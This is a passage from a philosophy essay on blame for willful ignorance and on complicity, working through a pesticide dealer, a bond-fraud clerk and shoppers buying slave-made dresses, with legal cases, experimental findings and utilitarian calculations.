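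Smart's verdict on the fourth lender is even stranger, since it implies that a person who lends a car hoping for a crash has done the right thing because the crash never came. Hardly anyone would accept this, although Mason notes that philosophers disagree about whether a careless driver who kills nobody acts as wrongly as one who has the same state of mind but kills a pedestrian. Smart can reply that "right" means only that the loan turned out for the best, and that the lender's motive was terrible. The prospective view doesn't need this explanation, because it judges the loan wrong as a bad risk at the time the lender handed over the keys.

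## How much blame chosen ignorance deserves

Suppose the lender in Race notices that the borrower is carrying a crash helmet, guesses that she may be going to race, and hands over the keys, saying, "Don't tell me where you're going." This lender chooses not to find out about the race. Philosophers call this willful ignorance, which means avoiding information because it might show that one's act is wrong.

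On the prospective view the loan was wrong, since asking one easy question might have saved the pedestrian. It is harder to say how much blame this lender deserves compared with one who knew.

### What makes ignorance willful

When the brother's wife writes to warn about the farmer, the dealer may leave her letter unread for different reasons. If it slips behind a radiator before the dealer sees it, selling the tin is an honest mistake. If the dealer lets the post pile up for weeks and never thinks that it might matter, the dealer is negligent, because a reasonable shopkeeper would have thought of it. But if the dealer recognises the wife's handwriting, has heard rumours about the family, guesses what the letter is about and puts it in a drawer, the dealer is choosing not to confirm a suspicion that could be checked in a minute.

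This last dealer roughly fits the account of willful ignorance given by Alexander Sarch, a philosopher of law. Sarch counts people as willfully ignorant if they have a suspicion, could reasonably check it, and choose not to, whatever their motive.

Wieland's *Willful Ignorance* (2016) treats the motive for ignorance as central. It starts from four examples by the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams: a torturer who calls one of her methods "the parrot's swing", a banker who insists on not knowing how her firm makes its profits, a mother who doesn't ask how her son can afford expensive presents, and a university administrator who refuses to investigate a harassment complaint. In each case, the person could and should have considered a fact that would show somebody to be acting wrongly, but didn't because considering it would have been inconvenient.

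The inconvenience can take different forms. The banker wants to keep making money. The administrator failed to prevent the harassment and does not want to look bad. The mother loves her son and does not want to learn that he deals drugs. Wieland presents these conditions as sufficient for willful ignorance but does not claim they are necessary.

The two accounts disagree about people who never notice that they are avoiding anything. Wieland counts an ancient slaveholder as willfully ignorant if the prospect of an unwelcome answer kept her from asking whether slavery was wrong, even if she never had any suspicion, whereas on Sarch's account she is not. Wieland's account captures self-deception better, but it makes willful ignorance hard to tell from negligence, since the only difference may be a motive that the person is unaware of. Suspicion also matters for blame, because a dealer who suspects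 something is aware of having a reason to open the letter.

### The copied fryer

The best-known legal test for chosen ignorance comes from *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided 8–1. The French company SEB held a U.S. patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong and copied everything except its looks. The fryer had no U.S. patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents that its product might infringe, but did not tell him that it was a copy. He missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha sold its fryers to Sunbeam, which resold them in the United States.

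Pentalpha was an enabler here, and Sunbeam was the principal. The Court held that a company is liable for inducing infringement only if it knows that the acts it induces are infringements. Pentalpha said that it had not known about the patent until SEB sued Sunbeam. The Court answered that willful blindness can take the place of knowledge if the defendant

- believes there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
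- takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

Pentalpha's president was a named inventor on many American patents and knew that goods made for foreign markets usually lack American patent markings. The judges could think of no reason why he withheld information from the lawyer except to be able to claim ignorance later.

The Court made this standard stricter than recklessness and negligence. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk of wrongdoing, and a negligent person should have known of such a risk but did not. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk, and the Supreme Court thought this test too weak.

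A dealer who thinks the letter is probably a warning and hides it in a drawer seems to meet both conditions of the legal test. A dealer who never asks any customer anything would probably meet neither, even if one buyer in 100 is a poisoner, because a 1% chance is not a high probability and failing to ask is not obviously a deliberate action. On the prospective view, selling without any check is still wrong when a good check would take little time or money. The legal test cannot guide what dealers ought to do, because it is meant to identify people whom a court may treat as if they had known.

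Justice Kennedy dissented, writing that "willful blindness is not knowledge", since someone can think a thing probable and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted the traditional rationale for the doctrine, that willfully blind people are just as culpable as those who know. He did not think it was obvious that a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying in court is as bad as one who knowingly arranges the lie. Even if the two were equally bad, he argued, that would matter only to a law concerned with retribution, and the purpose of patent law is utilitarian.

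A utilitarian has a reason to side with the majority all the same. The selfish dealer with one poisoner per 100 customers earned 1 unit per customer by not checking and 0.99 by checking, because only knowing sales to poisoners brought a 50-unit loss. If unchecked sales to poisoners brought the same loss, not checking would earn only

1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.5,

and the dealer would check.

But this does not justify treating the two dealers equally. A penalty of just over 1 unit for each unchecked sale to a poisoner would make checking worthwhile. If the check cost the dealer 0.2 units per customer, the penalty would have to be just over 21. If the police traced only one poisoning in ten back to the shop, the penalty would have to be ten times as large. The penalty that works best depends on the cost of checking and the chance of getting caught, and neither measures how bad the dealer's state of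 mind was.

### The equal culpability thesis

In 1994 Douglas Husak and Craig Callender gave the name "equal culpability thesis" to the claim that willfully ignorant wrongdoers are as blameworthy as those who know what they are doing. Many legal systems apply it, at least to people who carry drugs.

Blame here cannot depend on knowledge in the strict sense. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) retells Gideon Rosen's story of Dorfman, who kills his wife by putting arsenic in her tea. He bought it from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, so he had no good grounds for believing it was arsenic and did not strictly know that he was poisoning her. He is still as much to blame as if he had known. If the dealer with the drawer is less to blame than a dealer who read the letter, it must be because the first dealer was less confident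 that somebody would die.

Sarch builds on this. He holds that if two people commit the same criminal act and differ only in how sure they are of the fact that makes it criminal, the surer one is more culpable. Someone who sets fire to a house fairly confident that a person is inside is more culpable than someone who sees only a small chance of it. So for the sale itself, the dealer who hid the letter is less culpable than the dealer who read it.

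But Sarch thinks the dealer may be culpable a second time, for failing in a duty to investigate. Suppose that knowingly selling to the farmer deserves 10 points of blame, and selling on a strong suspicion deserves 6. If hiding the letter deserves another 4, the two dealers are equally blameworthy, but if it deserves only 1, the dealer who hid the letter is less blameworthy. Sarch offers no way to calculate these figures, but he says that failing to investigate is worse if finding out would have been easy, if the failure was deliberate, and if the reasons for it show disregard for other people.

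Sarch's example of someone who deserves little extra blame is Patty, whose son has been in trouble with the law. They have just made up after a long estrangement when he asks her to drive a sealed crate across town. She suspects it may contain something illegal and badly wants no part in that. After much agonising she decides not to look, because looking would show mistrust and ruin things between them. The crate contains drugs. Patty is less blameworthy than a courier who knows about the drugs and doesn't care. Sarch concludes that the equal culpability thesis is true of some willfully ignorant people and false of others.

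Wieland agrees with that conclusion but rejects the adding up. He points out that Sarch lists things that make ignorance worse without explaining why they do. Wieland thinks they do because they are signs of a bad motive, and he suggests judging the person's conduct as a whole by its motive. On this view, a dealer who hid the letter is as blameworthy as one who read it if their motives for selling the tin were equally bad.

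That raises the problem of how to compare motives. An obvious test is whether the ignorant person would have done the same thing with full information. Sarch objects that this blames people for a state of mind they never acted on, and so for their character. Wieland replies that the test only helps to reveal the motive they did act on, but he accepts that it fails in cases like Joe's. Joe forgets to put out his campfire and burns down a park. If he had remembered the fire, he would have burned the park down on purpose, because any thought of campfire safety sends him into a rage, but in fact he only forgot.

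Wieland therefore prefers to ask whether the person would still have done wrong if doing right had been easier. Patty would have refused to carry an unopened crate if her relationship with her son had been secure, so her motive is not very bad. A courier who would carry it even without needing the money has a worse motive. On this account, a willfully ignorant person and a knowing one are equally blameworthy if they would still have done wrong under equally many such changes in their circumstances.

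### Two dealers who would have refused

Imagine two dealers, Ruth and Martin, who each get the letter, suspect what it says, put it in a drawer, and sell the farmer a tin. Both would have refused to sell if they had read it. Ruth left it unread because the farmer is a good customer. Martin left it unread because the farmer is his son, they have only just begun speaking again, and reading accusations against him felt like a betrayal.

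Judging Ruth and Martin only by what they would have done with full information seems too lenient on Ruth, since it makes her no more culpable than Martin and less culpable than a dealer who read the letter and sold anyway. Sarch can blame Ruth more than Martin because her reason for hiding the letter shows much more disregard for the brother than Martin's does. If that disregard adds enough blame, she may be as culpable as the dealer who knew. On Sarch's account, it makes no difference that she would have refused to sell to someone she knew was a poisoner.

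Wieland's preferred test gives a less certain answer, because it depends on what counts as making the right thing easier. Martin would have read the letter if the farmer had been a stranger, and Ruth would have read it if the farmer had not been a customer. If removing the profit counts, her motive looks no worse than his. But by the same reasoning, a hired killer who kills only for payment would have a fairly good motive. Wieland's own examples suggest asking whether Ruth would have hidden the letter even if her shop had been thriving. That question is more sensible, but it assumes that poverty and love for a child are difficulties that excuse people, while the wish for one more sale is not. The test therefore can't tell us which motives are bad, because it already relies on a view about that.

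There is a more direct reason to think badly of Ruth. Suppose she would give up a profit of 1 unit rather than sell to a known poisoner, and would do so for the brother's sake. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the letter is a genuine warning, so reading it would have a 60% chance of costing her the profit and saving his life, which is the same trade at the same rate. If she would make the first trade out of concern for him, she should also be willing to read the letter. Since she isn't, she seems to care more about not knowing of the death than about preventing it.

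The argument does not apply to Martin, because reading the letter would require a sacrifice from him that refusing a known poisoner would not. It is also not conclusive about Ruth, who may have shoved the letter away in a moment of weakness without weighing anything. But it shows why "I would never have sold it if I had known" is a poor defence, because someone who says this truthfully still has to explain why they did not find out.

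### Tracing blame back to an earlier choice

Ruth was still suspicious when she sold the tin, but many people who choose ignorance have lost their suspicion by the time their ignorance does any damage. In 1983 Holly Smith, who also devised the case of Claire the manager, introduced the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later.

In the *Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy* (2023), James Goodrich gives the example of Anne, a trainee lifeguard who slips out of a class for ten minutes to smoke, aware that she may miss something important. While she is out, the class covers a special way of resuscitating infants. Later she pulls a drowning infant out of a pool and uses the method for adults, and the infant dies. Leaving the class was the benighting act, meaning the act that caused her ignorance. Everybody agrees that Anne is to blame for leaving, but they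 disagree about whether she is also to blame for the death.

Smith thinks Anne is not to blame for the death, because people are to blame for a wrong act only if it comes from a bad set of desires, and at the poolside Anne wanted only to save the child. Others think Anne is fully to blame. Goodrich thinks she is to blame to some degree. He proposes that doing something wrong makes a person culpable unless they have an excuse, so we need only show that Anne's ignorance is not a complete excuse, without also showing that the bad motive for her smoking break somehow carried over to the rescue.

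A utilitarian who bases blame on lack of concern will probably side with Smith. If another trainee went out to smoke with Anne but never had to rescue an infant, both took the same risk with other people's lives and were equally careless. Anne has more to regret, but it is hard to see why she deserves more blame. This reasoning does much less to reduce Ruth's blame, because selling the tin itself showed a lack of concern. She is to blame for the sale, and we don't have to trace that blame back to the drawer.

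Michael Zimmerman uses the idea of tracing to reach a much more radical conclusion. His argument runs as follows.

1. If people do wrong out of ignorance, they are blameworthy for it only if they are blameworthy for their ignorance.
2. People cannot choose their beliefs directly, so they are blameworthy for their ignorance only if it results from an earlier act for which they are blameworthy.
3. They are blameworthy for that earlier act only if they believed at the time that it was wrong. If they did not, they acted out of ignorance then too, and the argument starts again from step 1.

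It follows that all deserved blame traces back to an act that somebody did while believing it was wrong. Philip Robichaud's *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility* (2025), a review of Zimmerman's book of the same name, quotes Zimmerman calling this view "pretty radical". Most ignorance probably doesn't originate in such an act, so on this view much ordinary blame would be mistaken.

If Ruth thought "I really ought to read this" as she closed the drawer, Zimmerman can blame her for closing it. But if she had convinced herself that a shopkeeper has no business prying into family quarrels, he must hold her blameless unless that belief goes back to some earlier act that she knew was wrong. His theory therefore implies that the better people are at making excuses to themselves, the less often they deserve blame. This is very hard to accept, and the problem arises in the cases where willful ignorance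 is most common.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, some philosophers accept most of the argument but weaken step 3. They say a belief can make people blameworthy even if they aren't thinking of it at the time, so the uneasy belief Ruth had talked herself out of may be enough. Alexander Guerrero argues that people can be to blame if they go ahead while unsure whether an act is permissible, even if their uncertainty is nobody's fault. With either change, Ruth could be to blame after all.

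A more thorough reply bases blame on the lack of concern for others that an act expresses. An ancient slaveholder who beat a slave showed contempt for the slave's interests, whether or not she had ever wondered if slavery was wrong. On this view she is blameworthy for the beating itself, and there is no need to find an earlier moment when she knew better. Most philosophers who hold this view still require people to be aware of the relevant facts, such as what they are doing and what will probably happen. Ruth meets this requirement, because at the counter she is aware that the farmer may well use the tin to kill his brother.

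Critics reply that it is unfair to blame people who could not reasonably have been expected to do better. Matthew Talbert answers that it is not unfair to blame someone who knowingly hurt us, even if that person could not have been expected to see that it was wrong. His answer is debatable in the slaveholder's case. The objection hardly applies to Ruth, because it is reasonable to expect a shopkeeper to open an envelope.

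### Games in which people can avoid finding out

Psychologists and economists have studied how often people avoid this kind of information when it is free. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had participants choose between option A, which gave them $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which gave each person $5. When participants could see all the amounts, only 26% chose A.

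In another version, choosers saw only their own payments. The stranger might get $1 from A and $5 from B, as before, or the other way round, and choosers could find out by clicking a button. Yamamoto and Hashimoto (2025) report in *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* that 56% of the choosers clicked and 63% made the selfish choice. So 44% did not look, although many people who were shown both people's payments had been willing to give up a dollar.

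A utilitarian would have clicked. If the two arrangements are equally likely, choosing A without looking produces an average of $9 for the pair. Looking first and choosing the larger total produces an average of $10.50, so the click is worth $1.50. People who skipped it did less good than they could have, but the stakes were too small for them to deserve much blame.

Later work has confirmed the basic result. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replicated it in a double-blind experiment that controlled for other explanations. Vu and colleagues' (2023) meta-analysis, *Ignorance by Choice*, combined 56 treatment effects from experiments of this type, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Forty percent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others. When participants could avoid this information, the proportion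 of altruistic choices was 15.6 percentage points lower than when they were given it.

Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, found that the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 published studies that used the hidden-payment game. Small changes in the design can have a large effect. In an earlier experiment by Grossman, 42% stayed ignorant if they had to press a button to see the stranger's payment, but only 25% did if the screen asked whether they wanted to see it. Sympathy seems to matter less than one might hope. Yamamoto and Hashimoto told some of their 200 Japanese participants that the stranger had just lost most of an earlier payment. Among participants who could avoid seeing the stranger's payoff, 62% did so when the stranger had lost money, compared with 60% when the stranger had lost nothing.

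Staying ignorant does not prove that somebody wanted an excuse, since some people don't pay attention and others dislike making difficult choices. Anyone who doesn't look, for whatever reason, will naturally take the $6, because it is the better payment on the screen. Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) tried to separate these motives in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* by giving the same people several kinds of choice. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5% stayed ignorant. When they divided it between two charities, with nothing to gain themselves, 20.4% still did. Even when one option was simply better for one charity and no worse for the other, 13.5% did not look.

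About 17% of the sample gave generously when they could see everything but chose selfishly when they could avoid looking. Among people who stayed ignorant only when their own money was at stake, 52% followed this pattern, as Ruth would, and another 43% were selfish both times. So even among people who seem to want an excuse, many would apparently have done the same thing with full knowledge. A rule that blames people as though they had known whenever they fail to look will treat those who would have been generous and those who would have been selfish anyway alike.

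### What people think the willfully ignorant deserve

Most people do not accept the equal culpability thesis in its general form. Reviewing the research, *A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reports that people blame willfully ignorant agents less than those who act with full knowledge, but considerably more than those who are ignorant by accident.

People may draw three kinds of conclusion when somebody avoids information. First, they may conclude that the person already suspected the truth. Even children judge that someone who turns down an easy chance to learn something must already know it. Second, they may conclude that the information would not have changed what the person did. In one experiment, participants thought that a chief executive who chose to stay ignorant of a product's harmful effects would have been more likely to launch it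 despite knowing about them than one who was ignorant by accident. Third, they may draw conclusions about the person's character. Participants in one study expected willfully ignorant defendants to steal if given the chance.

Two findings fit Wieland's idea that avoiding information matters as a sign of something else. First, when researchers told participants what the executive would have done with full knowledge, it mattered less to them whether the ignorance had been willful. If people thought of avoiding information mainly as an additional offence, what the executive would have done should have made little difference to the blame. Second, people blame willful ignorance less when finding out would have been expensive, presumably because the expense suggests a more innocent motive. However, Kirfel and colleagues note that people sometimes punish the avoidance itself, as Sarch would expect.

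None of this shows how much blame anyone deserves. Most people might be too lenient with Ruth because they have done similar things themselves. Philosophers do rely on common judgements about cases, so people's rejection of the general thesis counts somewhat against it, but the restricted versions that Sarch and Wieland defend also reject that thesis. The experiments are more useful for testing factual assumptions, such as the assumption that people who don't ask have something to hide. This is true of only some of them, so a court or a neighbour who wants to blame the right people has to find out which.

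The evidence matters more directly to utilitarians who, like Sidgwick and Smart, ask whether it is useful to blame people. If dealers are blamed less when they don't know, they have a reason not to find out, and removing that advantage may save lives, whatever Ruth deserves. But blame may not be the easiest remedy, since Grossman's participants were much more likely to look when they were asked on screen whether they wanted to.

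## Whether complicity is a wrong of its own kind

Utilitarians can criticise an enabler without using the word "complicity", by pointing to the risk the enabler created, the warning the enabler did not read, or the lack of concern the act reveals. Philosophers who think complicity is a wrong of its own kind believe these criticisms leave something out. The disagreement is clearest when the enabler's help makes no difference to what happens.

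Suppose the directors of an investment firm are selling worthless bonds to pensioners. A clerk who knows the bonds are worthless prepares the certificates that the directors post to the buyers. He has nothing against the pensioners and only wants his wages. If he had refused, a colleague would have prepared the same certificates that afternoon, and the pensioners would have lost the same money.

### Five accounts of the clerk

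Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, holds that an accomplice must contribute causally to the wrong. Principals and accomplices both change the world, but accomplices do so through principals. Someone whose offer of help has no effect on the principal has only attempted to be an accomplice.

The clerk's help has an effect, because the directors post his certificates. Gardner does not think that being unnecessary makes it innocent. By doing the work, the clerk added his own contribution to the fraud and prevented the one his colleague would have made. He cannot treat these as cancelling out, because he has to answer for his own contribution in a way that he does not have to answer for his colleague's. He can cite preventing his colleague's contribution as a justification only if that was why he acted. Oskar Schindler could use that defence, but the clerk cannot, because he acted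 for his wages.

It is odd to make so much depend on the clerk's reasons. Suppose he knew that his colleague would also have copied and sold the pensioners' bank details. By preparing the certificates himself, he spared the pensioners a second theft, even if that was not why he did it. A utilitarian would count this benefit in favour of the act, though not of the clerk's character.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in a précis of their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to somebody else's wrong. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a principal. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, adds that on their account accomplices must act voluntarily and must know, or should know, that they are contributing to a wrong. The clerk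 meets these conditions. Even if the directors had never used his certificates, he might still count as complicit, because his work would have mattered if something had happened to the other copies. A back-up assassin who never has to fire is complicit for the same reason.

Lepora and Goodin also grade complicity. According to the summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, they calculate an accomplice's blame as

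(responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

Responsibility depends on how freely the accomplice acted and how much they knew. Contribution depends on factors such as how essential the help was, how close it came to the wrong, and whether the accomplice could have undone it. Suppose the fraud scores 100 for badness, and the clerk scores 1 for responsibility, 0.05 for contribution and 0 for shared purpose. His blame is then 5. If the directors had forced him at gunpoint, his responsibility and his blame would both be 0. If his responsibility were still 1 but he hated the pensioners and scored 20 for shared purpose, his blame would be 25. The formula multiplies contribution by badness, but not shared purpose. Wanting a petty theft to succeed could therefore add as much blame as wanting a massacre to, unless the score for shared purpose already reflects the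 difference.

Kutz (2007) argues in *Causeless complicity* that people can be accomplices without making any difference to the crime. He discusses a New Zealander called Larkin, who overheard some men at a party talking about robbing a liquor store and went to keep watch outside without telling them. Kutz supposes that Larkin was there during the burglary, but that another lookout shouted a warning a split second before he could. Larkin's help would then have had no effect, but Kutz would still count him as an accomplice. The more serious case he has in mind is the United States government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending brutal interrogation methods after September 2001. He thinks many of the abuses would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused, and some may have happened before they wrote anything.

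In an earlier book, *Complicity* (2000), Kutz explained this through "participatory intentions", or intentions to do one's part in what a group does together. If one friend buys the cheese for a picnic and another buys the wine, each is an author of the whole picnic. In the same way, people who intentionally take part in a group's wrong are accountable for all of it, whatever difference they made.

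The clerk may protest that he intended only to fill in certificates. Kutz considered a similar excuse from Miriam, a pacifist whose university research is funded by the Defense Department and will probably be used in weapons. He argued that she cannot make sense of her work without referring to the department's goals. Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), objects that this works only if people find their own excuses hard to believe, and some don't. She proposes asking whether the excuse fits the organisation's rules and aims, whatever the person believes. If the firm exists to sell worthless bonds, the clerk cannot coherently describe himself as doing honest office work there. This rules out self-deception as an excuse, but it also makes complicity depend on the kind of firm that employs him, since he would have a better excuse for the same work in a crooked department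 of an otherwise honest bank.

Lawson drops the requirement of intention because he thinks motorists are accountable for the damage from climate change, although none of them aims at it. He holds people accountable when they knowingly contribute to a harm that results from what many people do. To avoid blaming everybody equally, he makes blame depend on how far people's roles require them to treat the harmful result as a goal. In a firm that sells land mines, the sales director has to promote the mines, an engineer has to make them work, and a shipping clerk only has to see that parcels arrive. The clerk who prepares bond certificates is much like the shipping clerk, so Lawson can blame him a little. This test works less well for motorists, since driving to work doesn't require anyone to treat a warmer climate as a goal.

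Bennett (2021), in *Complicity and Normative Control*, bases one kind of complicity on permission. People with authority over a house, a car or a pub can decide whether to permit what others do there. Bennett holds that if they have an obvious duty to withdraw permission from a wrong, could easily do so, and don't, they share the blame for it. In one of his examples, a publican's customers refuse to leave after closing time, and throwing them out would be impossible or dangerous. Bennett thinks the publican should still tell them that they no longer have his permission to stay. If he says nothing, he is complicit, even though telling them would not have made anyone leave.

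The clerk has no authority over the firm, so this account does not apply to him. It would apply if the directors asked to print his signature on the certificates, because he could refuse. Even if they then forged it, they would be doing so without his permission. Bennett presents giving permission as only one way to be complicit, so he can accept some other explanation of what the clerk did wrong.

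The table gives the verdicts on the clerk and on a second version of the case, in which the directors ask for a spare set of certificates and never use it. The last row assumes that the clerk is certain his refusal would change nothing.

| Account | What makes someone complicit | Certificates used, but a colleague would have made them | Spare certificates, never used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gardner | An unjustified causal contribution | Complicit | Attempted complicity at most |
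| Lepora and Goodin | A knowing contribution, actual or potential | Slightly complicit | Slightly complicit if the spares might have been needed |
| Kutz | An intention to take part | Complicit | Complicit |
| Lawson | Knowing participation | Blameworthy, less than the directors | Blameworthy, less than the directors |
| Bennett | Permitting a wrong where one has authority | Not complicit on this ground | Not complicit on this ground |
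| Act utilitarianism | No separate test | Not wrong | Not wrong |

### The consequentialist reduction

Consequentialists can argue that "complicity" is just a name for producing bad results through somebody else's wrong act, and that it adds no further wrong. They then assess the clerk's choice with the ordinary calculation. Suppose the fraud would deprive the pensioners of 10,000 units of well-being, there is a 1% chance that his refusal would expose or stop it, and he would lose a job worth 60 units to him if he refused. Refusing prevents an expected loss of 100 units, so it is better by 40. He can also report the directors to the police, which might stop the fraud even if merely refusing would not.

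The reduction works well for ordinary cases. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, compares a man who asks a friend to murder his enemy, thinking the friend is 60% likely to do it, with a man who builds a killing machine that works 60% of the time. In both cases the enemy dies. Bazargan-Forward argues, much as Blomberg does about Stringer and Omar, that both men are liable because each culpably did something that caused a death.

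One objection is that some wrongs cannot be committed through another person. If a man pays a witness to lie, only the witness has lied. Gardner thinks the same is true of killing. He defines a killer as someone who causes a death in some way other than by contributing to a killing by someone else, so on his definition a person who hires a hitman causes a death without being a killer. Bazargan-Forward answers that this is only a point about which verb to use. Paying for a lie is morally much the same as telling it, except that the person who pays is usually less certain that the lie will be told.

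Gardner has also attacked a more ambitious form of the reduction, on which there are no accomplices at all. *Moore on Complicity and Causality* (Gardner 2008) sets out the argument step by step for the case of the hitman.

1. The hitman does wrong by causing a death.
2. The client does wrong by causing the hitman to cause it.
3. If the client causes the hitman to cause the death, the client also causes the death.
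4. So the client commits the same wrong as the hitman.
5. So there are no accomplices, only principals.

Gardner replies that the fifth step does not follow from the fourth, because the client might be guilty both as a killer and as an accomplice to the hitman. He also rejects the third step. The client certainly contributes causally to the death, but there are different kinds of causal contribution, and contributing through another person may be a different kind from killing.

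That is a good answer to someone who wants to abolish the word "accomplice", but most consequentialists do not need to. They can agree that the client and the hitman did different things and still ask why the difference should matter if a death was equally likely to follow from each. Gardner says it matters because each of us answers directly for our own acts and only indirectly for other people's. He complains that strict consequentialists have to deny this, which would leave their theory addressed to nobody. But a consequentialist can tell the clerk that he must answer for what he does at his desk, and that its effects include what the directors do with the certificates. This does not treat the clerk's acts and the directors' acts as the same.

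Bazargan-Forward accepts most of the reduction but thinks it fails when many people together give more help than the wrongdoer needs. Suppose a villain promises to hire an assassin if enough criminals send money. Hundreds do, and the total is far more than the assassin charges, so no single donation makes a difference. Bazargan-Forward holds that each donor is still liable for the murder, because the donors made the villain their agent by accepting the promise. The relationship is fairly weak because nobody signed anything, but having a life at stake strengthens it.

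Consequentialists can explain much of what is wrong with donating without appealing to agency, since a donor who cannot see the total takes a real risk of paying for a murder. This explanation fails if the donor knows that the fund is already full. The agency account, however, gives no further grounds for blaming the clerk. Because he acts on behalf of the directors, it makes them liable for what he does and leaves him answerable only for what he caused.

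### Murders and accidents

The reduction would need amending if murders were worse than accidents that kill the same number of people. Suppose the pesticide dealer can afford either a child-proof cap that would prevent one fatal accidental poisoning a year or a check on customers that would prevent one murder a year. As with the two pistol coaches, utilitarians have no preference unless the murder has worse side effects, for example because a successful murderer is likely to kill again.

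Other consequentialists count violations of people's rights as bad results in addition to the loss of well-being. If being murdered is worse than dying by accident by 500 units, preventing the murder is worth 2,500 units instead of 2,000, and the dealer ought to buy the check. The share of poisoners at which selling breaks even also changes, from 1 in 201 to

10/(10 + 2,500) = 1/251.

So enabling a wrong is worse than enabling an equally harmful accident, and the dealer has to be more careful. But the sale is worse only because a murder is a worse thing to bring about, and the calculation does not include the dealer's complicity.

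The right size for the extra weight is hard to determine. A police officer may have time to save either one person from a gunman or two people from a flood. If the violation of the victim's rights weighed more than the loss of a life (2,000 units), the officer would have to let two people drown to prevent one murder. Few people would accept this, and the families of the drowned would have a strong complaint. A small extra weight is more believable, though someone who thinks the murdered person and the drowned person lost the same thing can reasonably give it no weight.

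Aiming to minimise rights violations can also require a person to commit one. Gardner imagines kidnappers who will torture a hundred innocent people to death unless their prisoner tortures one. If torture is bad whoever does it, and the aim is to minimise it, the prisoner should torture the one. Gardner sympathises with people who reason this way, whom he calls agent-neutralists. Agent-relativists hold that people should care more about avoiding their own wrongs than about preventing other people's. Agent-neutralists can still care mainly about their own conduct in daily life, because people are usually best placed to control themselves.

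The directors violate the pensioners' rights whether or not the clerk prepares the certificates, so giving those violations extra weight does not make his act any worse. Suppose we also count his complicity as a bad result, worth 5 units. If he refuses, his colleague becomes complicit instead, which also counts as 5 units, so the totals are still equal. His refusal would improve the total only if nobody replaced him, as with the spare certificates. To condemn him in the original case, we have to say that he should care more about his own complicity than about his colleague's.

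Gardner tries to condemn the clerk without saying this, by insisting that the clerk justify his own contribution. This explains why the clerk owes the pensioners an explanation, but it explains less well why he should have refused if he knew that the papers would go to the next desk. Gardner also mentions that help often makes the difference. That may justify a general rule against helping wrongdoers even when the help turns out to be unnecessary, but a rule utilitarian could make the same argument.

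Kutz also relies on likely effects when he defends the law on accomplices. He thinks courts may punish help that made no difference because help of that type tends to make crimes more likely. But he does not think likely effects are all that matters morally. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains that he adds complicity to ordinary causal responsibility. Complicity, in his view, arises from taking part in what a group does.

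### Buying from wrongdoers

People often face the clerk's situation as customers. Katz compares two shoppers. Aisha finds Bob selling embroidered dresses from a cart, and he tells her that enslaved children make them. Carla finds similar dresses at Big Box, a national chain, and learns from a website that its suppliers use child slaves. If Aisha does not buy, Bob may notice and make fewer dresses. But suppose Big Box sells a million dresses a year and would reconsider only if sales fell below 10,000. Then 990,000 other people would have to stop buying before Carla's refusal could matter.

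Most people think neither woman should buy a slave-made dress. If only making a difference counted, Aisha could avoid doing wrong by shopping at Big Box instead, which sells so many more of these dresses that her purchase would make no difference. An act utilitarian has to accept this embarrassing conclusion if the facts are really as described.

Some philosophers have tried to show that Carla joins in the wrong. Katz discusses David Schwartz's view that she takes part in a joint activity with Big Box, which could not succeed without customers, and Adrienne Martin's view that she joins a group of consumers whose function is to signal demand. Katz objects that Carla just wants a dress, and isn't trying to make a profit for Big Box or to signal anything on behalf of other shoppers. Tristram McPherson makes the more modest claim that she fills a role in Big Box's plan. Katz agrees, but thinks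 we need to say what connects her to the plan, given that Big Box already has plenty of people to fill the role.

Katz's own answer is that Carla can contribute to the wrong without making a difference to it. Suppose 10,000 strangers each throw a rock at a man, all the rocks hit him at once, and any ten would have killed him. No single rock was necessary, but it would be strange to say that none of the throwers helped to cause his death. One explanation is that a rock counts as a cause if it belongs to some group of rocks that was enough to kill him and would not have been enough without it. Carla's payment likewise belongs to many possible groups of 10,000 payments that would have kept the dresses in the shops. Someone who takes an unsold dress out of the bin behind the shop makes no payment, so she does not contribute to the wrong.

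The rock throwers are more obviously guilty than Carla. Unless they know about one another, utilitarians can condemn them, like the two men who separately poisoned one woman's tea, because each took a serious risk of killing somebody. Carla knows that her payment is one of a million. So she may well help to cause the wrong, as Katz argues, but we still need to know why this kind of causing matters.

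Katz admits that it may not matter very much. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a tiny contribution makes for a tiny wrong, even when the wrong is slavery. Suppose, for illustration, that this gives Carla a reason of 1 unit against buying. Katz considers three versions of her choice:

- A fair-trade shop sells an equally nice dress at the same price. Carla has no good reason to choose the slave-made one, so buying it is wrong.
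- The fair-trade dress costs three times as much, and Carla is a mother on a low income who needs a dress for her daughter's first day at school. If the extra cost is worth 5 units to her family, it outweighs the reason against buying.
- The fair-trade dress costs three times as much, but Carla can easily afford it. If the extra cost is worth half a unit, buying the slave-made dress is wrong, though Katz is less sure about this version.

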